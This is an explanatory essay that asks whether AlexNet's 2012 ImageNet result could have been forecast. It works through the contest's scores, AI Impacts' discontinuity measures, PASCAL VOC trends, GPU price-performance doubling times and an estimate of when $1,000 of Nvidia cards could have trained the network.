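# Was the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough forecastable from GPU price-performance trends?

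## What happened at ImageNet in 2012, and what would forecasting it have meant?

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs by the main object in them. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition between image-recognition programs. Each program could offer five labels per photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet's design and reports that its five labels left out the correct one for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

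The field changed course soon afterwards. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reviewed the contest's first five years and called 2012 a turning point. They found that by 2014 all of the top contestants relied heavily on networks of the same type. The historian Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits AlexNet with starting the approach that now prevails across AI.

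Krizhevsky trained the network on two gaming graphics cards. The computing speed per dollar of such cards had been rising for years, and their prices were public. Could someone who followed those prices, and knew of the smaller networks that researchers had already trained on such cards, have predicted the result? To answer that, we first need to define the result fairly exactly and specify which part of it the forecaster should have predicted.

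### The contest and its rules

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs from the web, in roughly 22,000 categories. The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), began in 2010 and uses 1,000 categories, some of them very similar (120 are breeds of dog). It was modelled on an older competition, the PASCAL VOC challenge, which in 2010 had 20 categories and 19,737 images, compared with ILSVRC's 1.46 million images that year. In 2012 the teams received 1,281,167 training images, with at least 732 in every category, and another 50,000 labelled images (the validation set) to check their work. The organisers then scored the programs on 100,000 test images whose labels they had kept secret.

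Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each photograph has only one label. But a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has hardly made a mistake. The rules in ImageNet (2012) therefore allowed five answers per image. The top-5 error is the fraction of test images for which none of the five answers matches the label. Picking five of the 1,000 possible labels at random would give an error of 99.5%.

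With 100,000 test images, chance has almost no effect on the ranking. Russakovsky and colleagues checked this by randomly drawing at least 20,000 new test sets from the original and rescoring the entries on each. In 99.9% of the draws, AlexNet's winning entry had an error rate between 14.9% and 15.7%, and the runner-up had one between 25.7% and 26.7%.

### How a network learns, and why on graphics chips

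A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many units. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In AlexNet that function is max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before, and the last produces a probability for every category. The weights start as small random numbers, so an untrained network's answers are no better than guesses.

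Training improves the weights by a procedure that goes by the name of backpropagation:

1. Run a batch of labelled images through the network (128 at a time, for AlexNet).
2. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the correct labels.
3. Work backwards from the last layer to the first, computing for every weight how much a small change in it would raise or lower that error.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and take the next batch.

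No programmer specifies which features the network should detect. Krizhevsky and colleagues inspected AlexNet's first layer after training and found detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, all produced by these small steps.

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image. This suits photographs because a wheel looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right. Reusing the filters reduces the number of weights but not the amount of arithmetic. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in all. The filters move across the image four pixels at a time, and each is applied at 55 × 55 positions. One image therefore needs 96 × 55 × 55 × 363, or about 105 million, multiplications in this layer.

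Those multiplications belong to 290,400 separate sums, none of which depends on the result of another. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip built to draw images, which requires many simple calculations in parallel. Training a network consists largely of repeated matrix multiplications, which, as Hsu explains, can be split up in the same way. An ordinary processor can do these calculations too, but far fewer at once.

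A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, or FLOP/s. Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. If its doubling time is two years, a speed that costs $8,000 today will cost $1,000 in six years. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one network. A forecast from GPU prices combines the doubling time with the training compute of some interesting network to estimate when an ordinary laboratory could afford to train it.

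### The network

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. About 38 million of those weights are in the first fully connected layer, which connects 9,216 inputs to 4,096 units. The convolutional layers hold few of the weights, but removing any of the middle ones lowered top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best answer, by about two percentage points.

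A network of this size caused two difficulties in 2012, only one of which involved hardware. The network did not fit on one Nvidia GTX 580, which had 3 GB of memory, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each of two cards and let them exchange data only at certain layers. A comparison network with half as many filters, trained on a single card, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher.

The other difficulty was overfitting. A network with very many weights can in effect memorise its training images and then do badly on new ones. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to constrain 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues expanded the data by training on random crops and mirror images, which gave 2,048 possible variants of each photograph. They also used dropout, a technique then only months old, which switches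 off each unit in two of the fully connected layters with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. The network overfitted badly if either measure was left out.

Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, and the function max(0, x) offset some of that increase. In a test with a smaller network and a smaller set of images, the team found that a network with max(0, x) reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh, a standard choice until then. A forecast based only on hardware trends would have missed this speedup, which equals about 2.6 doublings of price-performance (log₂ 6), or about five years of hardware progress if price-performance doubles every two years.

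Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. In total, the network processed about 115 million images, at 220 to 270 a second, and updated its weights around 900,000 times. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year changing the settings and retraining before the network beat its competitors, so the whole project took much longer than the five to six days of a single run.

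### The result

Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, which helps because different networks make partly different mistakes. They had first trained two of the seven on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million images, and then adjusted them to the contest's categories. The ImageNet (2012) results page lists the seven-network entry separately from a five-network entry because only the latter used just the images the contest supplied.

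| Entry | Training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest images only | 18.2% (validation set) |
| One network with an extra convolutional layer | Full collection, then contest images | 16.6% (validation set) |
| Average of five networks | Contest images only | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks (the winning entry) | Five on contest images only, two on the full collection first | 15.3% |
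| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |

The winning entry beat the runner-up by 10.9 percentage points. The lead was 9.8 points for the best entry on equal data and 8.0 for a single network. All three leads are far larger than the 0.9 points that separated the second, third and fourth teams.

Every one of AlexNet's rivals in the classification task used hand-designed features, meaning formulas people devised for describing an image, whereas AlexNet learned directly from the raw pixels. The University of Oxford's entry was typical. It cut the image into many overlapping patches, described each by its colours and by SIFT (a formula that summarises the directions of the brightness edges in a patch), and pooled the descriptions into one list of numbers for the whole image, known as a Fisher vector. A fairly simple classifier then learned which lists go with which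 category. The Tokyo team combined several such descriptions and gave each a learned weight.

Most computer vision researchers thought vision systems should be designed by hand. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They wrote that the field assumed training a network on labelled examples would never be enough to solve the problem. This is the winners' recollection and may be slightly biased, but Hsu also reports that veteran researchers remained unconvinced even when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October. A forecaster who had only polled the experts would probably have got the wrong answer.

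### What would count as a forecast

A hindcast is a forecast of a past event made only from information available before it. It guards against the tendency to see AlexNet as inevitable in hindsight. Every hindcast needs an information cutoff, the date after which nothing may be used, and the choice of date matters even within 2012. Hinton and colleagues released their paper on dropout in July, so a forecaster with a cutoff at the end of June would not know about dropout, one of AlexNet's two defences against overfitting. Entries closed on 30 September, participants received preliminary results on 8 October, and the organisers published the full results on 13 October.

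We need to specify what the forecaster knew as well as the date of the forecast, because some people knew more than others. The validation set labels came out in June, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found that validation and test errors never differed by more than about 0.1 points. The Toronto team could therefore have stated its own score almost exactly before submitting, but that would have been measurement and hardly forecasting. The more useful test is whether an outsider could have forecast the result from public information.

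Hindsight can also bias the choice of what to look at. Anyone reconstructing the forecast today already knows to look at GPUs, ImageNet and convolutional networks, but in 2011 each was one candidate among several. To make a fair hindcast, they have to justify choosing these three with reasons that were available before the cutoff.

The outcome itself splits into three questions, which a forecaster could get right or wrong separately:

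- **Whether:** would GPU-trained networks overtake hand-designed features at recognising objects in large and varied collections of photographs?
- **When:** in which year would they do so?
- **How much:** by how many points of top-5 error would they lead when they did?

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that neural networks will overtake other methods within ten years, a 20% chance of naming the right year if they do, and a 20% chance of getting the margin roughly right if the year is right. These are respectable odds for a hard problem, but the probability of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%. People who call the breakthrough predictable and people who call it a surprise may be thinking of different parts of the forecast.

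Of these questions, whether networks would win allows the most error, since a forecast can be off by years and still come true. It does need a horizon, such as ten years, or it can never fail. GPU prices alone cannot settle the question, because every method can use cheaper computation. Russakovsky and colleagues record that a University of Amsterdam team had already used a GPU in the 2011 contest to train a classifier on hand-designed features. The forecaster needs evidence that networks gain more from extra computation and data than their rivals do. Krizhevsky and colleagues had such evidence. Their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This is a forecast based equally on faster hardware and more data, but it appeared in the paper that announced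 the result, after any usable cutoff. An outsider would have had to find the same pattern in earlier, smaller networks.

The year is where a price curve ought to be most useful, and the arithmetic is simple. Let C be the training compute the network needs, B the budget in dollars, s the number of seconds one is willing to wait, and u the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a program achieves. Let P be price-performance at some starting date and T its doubling time. The network becomes affordable

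T × log₂ (C / (B × P × u × s))

years after the starting date. A mistake by a factor k in any of the quantities inside the bracket moves the answer by T × log₂ k years. If price-performance doubles every two years, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two about the budget is out by two years, and one who is wrong by a factor of ten about the training compute is out by 6.6. Since the contest had run only three times by 2012, an error of that size makes the date close to useless. Nor does the formula give more than an earliest date for a given design and budget. Somebody still has to want to build the network, have the images to train it on, and finish before a deadline that comes once a year.

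Price trends help least in forecasting the margin of victory. Price-performance is measured in FLOP/s per dollar and error as a percentage of photographs misclassified, so the forecaster needs a rule for converting one to the other, fitted to networks that existed before the cutoff. Even a perfect rule for a single network would have given 18.2%. The winning entry did 2.9 points better through averaging and extra data, which accounts for more than a quarter of the margin. The margin also depends on the runner-up's 26.2% error, which was achieved by people improving hand-designed features, whose progress had its own trend.

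## How far did the result depart from the earlier trend?

A forecaster who ignored hardware could have made a prediction for 2012 by extending the contest's earlier scores. The gap between that prediction and AlexNet's score is one measure of how surprising AlexNet was. Russakovsky and colleagues list the best entries up to 2014, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports the winning score for 2015.

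| Year | Best entry | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Best entry with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and two US universities | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 2.4 points (9%) | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 9.4 points (36%) | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (a company) | 11.7% | 4.7 points (29%) | 11.2% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 5.0 points (43%) | 11.4% |
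| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% | 3.1 points (46%) | – |

The top-5 errors up to 2014 are from entries trained only on the contest's own images, so the 2012 figure is AlexNet's 16.4%, not the 15.3% with which it won. The 2014 figure of 11.4% is higher than the winner's 6.7% because it came from a different team.

The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, to 25.8%. If it had fallen by the same amount again, it would have been 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, which is 7.0 points lower than that projection. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, which is 2.8 points higher than the projection and slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

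The straight-line trend cannot continue for long, because it would reach zero error before the end of 2021. If the error instead falls by the same proportion every year, the forecast for 2012 is 25.8 × (25.8 / 28.2) = 23.6%. The choice of curve makes almost no difference to a forecast one year ahead, but it considerably changes the estimate of how many years early AlexNet arrived.

### The jump in years

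AI Impacts is a research group that studies sudden advances in past technologies for clues about AI. It measured this one in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in February 2020. The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, has three steps: work out the average yearly progress before the event, divide the new progress by it, and subtract the years that actually passed. On the raw error rate this gives

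(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years.

AI Impacts considers the raw error a poor scale because it expects that cutting the error from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which counts every halving equally, and with the reciprocal (1 divided by the error), which gives later halvings more weight. AlexNet was about 4 years ahead of the earlier trend on the logarithm and about 6 on the reciprocal. AI Impacts uses the term "substantial discontinuity" only for jumps of at least ten years, and AlexNet falls short of that on all three scales.

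How good would AlexNet have had to be to pass? The same formula, run backwards, gives the last column below.

| Scale | Trend forecast for 2012 | AlexNet's lead over the trend | Error needed for a ten-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 23.4% | 3 years | Impossible |
| Logarithm | 23.6% | 4 years | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal | 23.8% | 6 years | 13.3% |

On the raw scale, no program could have passed the test, because even one with no errors would have been only 25.8 / 2.4 − 1 = 9.75 years ahead. It was possible to pass the other two tests, but AlexNet's entry with extra data, at 15.3%, would still have fallen short on both (4.9 and 7.1 years).

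The ten-year threshold also suits a different purpose from ours. AI Impacts chose it to compare technologies as different as bridges, ships and explosives, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts nuclear weapons some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight. Six years is small by comparison, but a forecaster who extended the three curves would have expected an error rate of 16.4% in about 2015, 2016 or 2018, depending on the scale, which is badly late for someone trying to name the year.

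### How much can two points support?

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, and the contest had exactly two. According to the case study, this leaves the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". A line through two points always fits perfectly, so there is no scatter to indicate how far a normal year's result might fall from the trend.

Small changes to the earlier results would change the verdict. If the 2010 winner had had an error rate of 27.2% instead of 28.2%, earlier progress would look slower and AlexNet would be just over ten years ahead of the trend on the reciprocal scale. A one-point difference would not be surprising, since only eleven teams took part in 2010 and four in 2011.

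The jump nearly disappears if the trend is drawn from the 2011 winner's own scores. That team, from Xerox, had also entered in 2010, with an error rate of 33.6%, and cut it by 7.8 points in a year. Extending its line and ignoring the 2010 winner gives a prediction of 18.0% for 2012, which puts AlexNet only two or three months ahead of the trend. This is probably a bad way to forecast, since a team that is behind can copy the leaders and will slow down once it catches up. A joint entry from Xerox and the French institute INRIA managed only 27.1% in 2012. But the two winning scores alone are not enough to rule the method out.

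The test may also have become slightly harder. The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 contest and again before the 2012 one. Russakovsky and colleagues regard the years as comparable because the number of categories and the amount of data stayed the same, but the teams' notes on the ImageNet results page suggest a small increase in difficulty. Xerox and INRIA reported an improvement of about 2% over the previous year's training strategy on the validation images, yet their test error was higher than Xerox's in 2011. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% below that of its previous system, but its test error only fell from 31.0% to 29.6%. If both percentages are relative changes, not percentage points, the old systems would have done one to two points worse on the 2012 photographs than they did in 2011.

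That would make AlexNet's score a little more impressive than it looks, and it may explain why results from hand-designed features seemed to get worse. A shift of the same size between 2010 and 2011 would matter far more, because the estimate of earlier progress depends entirely on a difference of 2.4 points. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a shift occurred.

AI Impacts did the arithmetic correctly, but its verdict of "no ten-year discontinuity" is weak evidence that progress was smooth. AI Impacts separately labels a jump "robust" if it clearly breaks with an established trend. Two earlier points were too few to establish a trend, so AlexNet could hardly have earned that label whatever it scored.

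### The longer record of PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC, the competition that ILSVRC was modelled on, ran every year from 2006 to 2012. For each of 20 kinds of object, a program had to rank the test photographs by its estimate of how likely each was to contain one. Each ranking was scored by average precision, which is 100% if every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it. A program's overall score was the mean over all 20 kinds, and higher is better.

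The PASCAL VOC record has a clear advantage over ILSVRC's because later entries could also be scored on the 2009 test set. This was possible because, from 2009, the organisers kept the old photographs and added new ones. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports that the best overall score on that test set rose gradually from 2009 to 2012. The best score for each kind of object was also higher at the end than at the start, though some dipped in between. Part of the gain may come from data, because the number of training images grew from 7,054 to 11,540 over the same period.

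To put a rate on this progress we need scores from a single test over a longer period. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) supplies some for the VOC test of 2007:

- 54.5% for a standard hand-designed method from 2008
- 61.7% for an improved Fisher vector from 2010
- 73.4% for convolutional networks from late 2013
- 82.4% for a better network in 2014

The gap to a perfect score shrank from 45.5 points in 2008 to 38.3 in 2010, or about 8% a year. ILSVRC's winning error rate fell by 9% between 2010 and 2011. The two measures differ enough that the similarity may be a coincidence, but it hints that ILSVRC's results in those two years were not unusual.

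AlexNet's successors barely departed from the trend on this test. Hand-designed methods gained 3.6 points a year from 2008 to 2010, and a straight line at that rate reaches 72.5% in 2013. The networks scored 73.4%, which made them about 0.2 years early by AI Impacts' method. This figure is fragile too, because the four methods the paper compares were not necessarily the best of their time, and there are no scores between 2010 and late 2013. *Fisher Kernel for Deep Neural Activations* (2014) gives 60.3% for a Fisher vector method of 2010, and with that score the networks were 1.5 years early. Either way, the jump is smaller than on ILSVRC, even though the networks benefited from training on ImageNet first.

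AlexNet would probably not have won the PASCAL VOC contest in 2012. *Deep FisherNet for Object Classification* (2016) took a network of AlexNet's design that was already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on the VOC images and obtained 76.3% on the 2012 test. That year's winner, a hand-designed system from a team led by the National University of Singapore, averaged 82.2%. The comparison slightly favors the Singapore system, which also used object detectors trained on boxes drawn around the objects, while the network was trained only on labels for whole images. The Singapore team also beat the next team by 7.9 points, so a wide margin in a single year did not require a neural network.

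PASCAL VOC is therefore a better guide than ILSVRC to how fast hand-designed features were improving, but it is a worse guide to when neural networks would overtake them, because its 11,540 training images were few for a network with 60 million weights to learn from. A forecaster who watched only PASCAL VOC scores would have seen no break in 2012. The small-image benchmarks that GPU-trained networks had already won would have been more useful.

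### A single step or a steeper slope?

In October 2012 the scores were consistent with two explanations. AlexNet might have been a one-off gain, after which errors would continue falling at the old rate from a lower level, or the field might have switched to a method that would keep improving faster than earlier ones had. The table compares the later winners with two simple forecasts. One continues the 2010–2011 rate from AlexNet's score, and the other uses the average proportional fall since 2010, updated after every contest.

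| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's score, then the old rate | 15.0% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Average rate since 2010, updated yearly | 12.5% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Actual winning error | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

Error rates fell by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, and the proportional falls in 2014 and 2015 were both larger than AlexNet's, so the departure from the earlier trend was more than a one-off jump. Measured in percentage points, the 2012 drop was still the largest, so on that scale there was a jump as well as faster improvement afterward.

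Part of the new slope came from researchers switching to convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of the 2013 entries used convolutional networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams. Network designs also improved, going from eight layers with weights in AlexNet to 152 in ResNet. The gap between two convolutional networks on the contest's separate task of locating objects shows how much design mattered. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) reports 31.4% average precision for its own network and 24.3% for the next best, although cheap hardware was available to both teams.

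The steep decline in error did not last. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task. If error had kept falling by 40% a year after ResNet won in 2015, it would have reached 1.3% by 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives human error rates of 19% for the median of five casual volunteers and 5.1% for the better of two trained annotators. AlexNet was the first winner to beat the volunteers' median, and ResNet beat the annotator three years later.

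A step does less harm than a change of slope to forecasts based on scores alone. It causes one large error, and the old rate works again once the starting level is corrected. After a change of slope, forecasts at the old rate get worse every year. Here they would have missed by 3.3 points in 2013, 7.0 in 2014 and 9.0 in 2015. AI Impacts' rule is to wait for a second surprising result before assuming a new, faster trend, which in this case means waiting until the 2013 contest.

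Such a rule would not have helped before AlexNet, because both earlier winners used hand-designed features and their scores gave no information about how well a large network would do. In the summer of 2012, the sensible forecast from those scores was an error of about 23.5%, with a wide range because there were only two earlier winning results. To treat 16.4% as a serious possibility, a forecaster needed a reason to expect a different kind of program and some idea of whether anyone could afford to train it yet.

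## When did GPU prices make such a network affordable?

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that each cost about $500 at launch. Whether $1,000 would have been enough in an earlier year depends on how fast the older cards were, how much computation the training took and how long a laboratory would wait. In theory, a laboratory willing to wait a month could have bought the necessary speed in late 2006, but one that wanted the result within a week could not have done so until early 2010.

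### What the cards cost

Each of the four gaming cards below was Nvidia's fastest single-chip model when it came out.

| Card | Launch | Launch price | Peak speed (billion FLOP/s) | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $600 | 346 | 0.58 | 768 MB |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | $650 | 622 | 0.96 | 1 GB |
| GTX 480 | March 2010 | $499 | 1,345 | 2.70 | 1.5 GB |
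| GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 | 1,581 | 3.17 | 1.5 GB |

Krizhevsky's GTX 580s were the 3 GB version, which some manufacturers sold separately. It probably cost somewhat more than $499. The GTX 280's price comes from a launch review by AnandTech, a hardware news site.

The speeds are theoretical peaks, which depend on how operations are counted. The 8800 GTX has 128 cores running at 1.35 billion ticks a second. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per tick, the peak is 128 × 1.35 × 2, or 346 billion FLOP/s. But AnandTech's *Tweaks and Enahancements in GT200* reproduces an Nvidia list that gives 518 billion for the same card and 933 billion for the GTX 280. These figures match a count of three operations per tick, including an extra multiplication that the older chips could sometimes do. The extra multiplication is of little use for training a network, which mostly needs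 multiplications and additions in pairs. In a slide presentation, Nvidia researcher Keckler (2011) leaves it out and counts one multiply-and-add per core per tick for all three chip generations.

The growth rate depends on how operations are counted. Counting two operations per tick for every card, price-performance rose 5.5-fold in the four years between the releases of the 8800 GTX and the GTX 580, doubling every 1.6 years. With Nvidia's higher figures for the older cards, it rose 3.7-fold, doubling every 2.1 years.

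Some cheaper cards offered more speed per dollar than the fastest ones. The 8800 GT, released in October 2007 for about $300, had a peak of 336 billion FLOP/s, which was more per dollar than the GTX 280 offered eight months later. In July 2010 the GTX 460 offered 907 billion FLOP/s for $199, or 4.6 billion per dollar, 44% more than the GTX 580. But both cheaper cards had less memory than the faster ones, and memory turned out to be important for AlexNet.

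### How fast was price-performance rising?

Four cards are too few for a reliable trend. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted one to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPU models in the data that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but with so few cards the interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI suspects that laboratories bought better cards over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. It considers 2.5 years the more accurate figure.

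AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports a much slower rate. Based on launch prices, the lowest available price per FLOPS fell at a rate of tenfold every 12.5 years or so, which means performance per dollar doubled every 3.8 years. Based on the prices shops charged from 2011 to 2020, a tenfold fall takes about 17 years, and the doubling time is 5.1 years. AI Impacts prefers the second figure because buyers pay shop prices.

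Most of the gap arises because Epoch AI's main fit follows the average card on sale, whereas AI Impacts followed the lowest price per unit of computing speed at each date. Epoch AI also tried a method closer to AI Impacts', using only the card with the best price-performance in each month. The doubling time then lengthened to 2.95 years, which means the best deals improved more slowly than the average card.

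The trend is even slower when measured with shop prices instead of launch prices. Old cards get cheaper as they age, so the best deal in early 2011 was already somewhat better than launch prices suggest, which left less room for improvement afterwards. The later starting date also explains a little of the slowdown, since launch prices from 2011 on give a tenfold fall in 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency mining, which drove up GPU prices in 2017, made little difference, as AI Impacts found almost the same rate when it stopped the series at the end of 2016. Inflation doesn't explain the slow rate either, because AI Impacts corrected for it, and the correction makes prices fall faster.

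In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 Nvidia data-centre cards released between 2007 and 2025. They found that speed at the precision AlexNet used doubled every 1.67 years. Prices rose by 14.8% a year, however, so speed per dollar grew by only 31.3% a year, doubling in about 2.5 years. The agreement with Epoch AI is partly a coincidence, because Krizhevsky used gaming cards and the later speeds in this study include gains from special circuits for matrix multiplication that no Nvidia card had in 2012.

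| Trend | Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| The four gaming cards above | 2006–2010 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI, cards used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, all cards | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, data-centre cards | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, best card each month | 2006–2021 | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest at launch | 2007–2020 | 3.8 years |
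| AI Impacts, cheapest in shops | 2011–2020 | 5.1 years |

The lowest price per FLOP/s on the market can also mislead someone who wants to train a network. AI Impacts found that this price did not improve between early 2009 and 2011, yet the price-performance of Nvidia's top cards almost tripled between June 2008 and March 2010. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia's rival AMD was already selling cheaper computing speed by early 2009. Rupp, in *CPU, GPU and MIC Hardware Characteristics over Time*, recalls that AMD once had a good lead in peak speed, apparently for calculations at higher precision than AlexNet needed, although it was Nvidia that promoted general-purpose computing. Krizhevsky wrote his training program in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which did not run on AMD's cards. A forecaster who tracked the lowest price per FLOP/s in 2010 would therefore have seen a stall that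 did not affect the Nvidia cards his program required.

### What did people expect at the time?

All the fits in the table came out after 2012 and rely on later data, so a fair hindcast cannot use them. But the forecaster would have had reasonable substitutes. Epoch AI's survey of earlier work includes two estimates, both mainly for ordinary processors. Nordhaus estimated in 2001 that computing per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it doubled every 1.7 or 2.3 years, depending on how one measures speed. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, is in the middle of this range.

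By 2011, engineers at Nvidia were worried about the pace of GPU improvement. *GPUs and the Future of Parallel Computing* (Keckler, Dally and colleagues, 2011) discussed the obstacles to scaling up GPUs and what researchers could do about them. In a keynote lecture the same year, Keckler (2011) said that smaller transistors no longer ran faster and that engineers could no longer lower the voltage to save power. Keckler expected each new generation of chips to be only 1.4 times as capable as the last, and even that was optimistic. With a new generation about every two years, capability would double roughly every four years.

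This warning was about physics, not prices, but a forecaster could reasonably have taken it as a reason to expect slower progress. It came too late to matter for AlexNet, because the cards that could train the network in a week were already on sale. A slowdown after 2011 would have affected later networks.

### How much computation did AlexNet need?

AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion FLOP to classify one image. The first of its eight layers accounts for about 210 million of these, from about 105 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.

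Learning from the image costs roughly three times as much as classifying it. After the forward pass, the backpropagation step works back through the layers and makes two calculations in each, both about as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. So the training compute is

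3 × 1.43 billion FLOP × 1.2 million images × 90 passes ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The number of images and the number of passes are both rounded. With the exact count of 1,281,167 images, the total would be 4.9 × 10¹⁷. The difference moves the dates below by about a quarter of a year at most, so the lower figure is accurate enough here.

Two GTX 580s have a combined peak of 3.16 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In five and a half days they could in theory have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so Krizhevsky's program used about 31% of that capacity. The figure is 34% if training took five days and 28% if it took six.

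The run cost very little. Each card draws up to 244 watts, so the pair used at most 64 kilowatt-hours in five and a half days, or a few dollars of electricity. If the cards lasted three years, the run used up about $5 of their purchase price. Almost the whole expense was buying the cards, and afterwards the owner could train more networks at very little extra cost.

### When could $1,000 buy it?

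Using the formula from the first section, the date t* on which the network becomes affordable is

t* = t₀ + T × log₂ (C / (B × P × u × s)).

Starting from the GTX 580, the values are:

- t₀, the launch date of the card: November 2010, or 2010.86 in decimal years
- T, the doubling time of price-performance: 2.5 years
- C, the training compute: 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- B, the budget: $1,000
- P, the card's price-performance: 3.17 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar
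- u, the utilisation: 0.31
- s, the training time: 604,800 seconds, for one week

With these numbers, $1,000 buys an actual speed of 9.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a week. AlexNet needed 0.78 times as much. Since log₂ 0.78 is −0.36, the date is 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9 years before November 2010, or about the end of 2009. Allowing a month for training moves the date to September 2004.

A single run understates the computing the project needed, because Krizhevsky spent about a year changing the settings and retraining. Two GTX 580s could have completed 66 full runs in that time, but it is unclear how many he finished. If a project needs 30 runs within a year, C is multiplied by 30, s becomes one year, and the formula gives the end of 2007. The result would then have followed a year later.

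We can check these dates against the older cards. The table shows how long $1,000 worth of each would have taken at the same utilisation. It includes fractions of a card, which can't be bought, so the numbers are for comparison only.

| Card | Days for one run | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX (November 2006) | 30 | 12 |
| GTX 280 (June 2008) | 18 | 20 |
| GTX 480 (March 2010) | 6.4 | 57 |
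| GTX 580 (November 2010) | 5.5 | 67 |

The formula's one-week date is fairly accurate, as the GTX 480 came out only three months later. The one-month date was two years too early, because price-performance in Nvidia's top cards rose faster between 2006 and 2010 than the long-run trend. Extrapolating backwards at 2.5 years per doubling therefore makes the older cards look better than they were. Thirty runs a year became possible between the releases of the GTX 280 and the GTX 480, probably in early 2009.

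(The last row of the table is not independent evidence. The 31% utilisation comes from AlexNet's own training time, so the formula has to return five and a half days for the GTX 580.)

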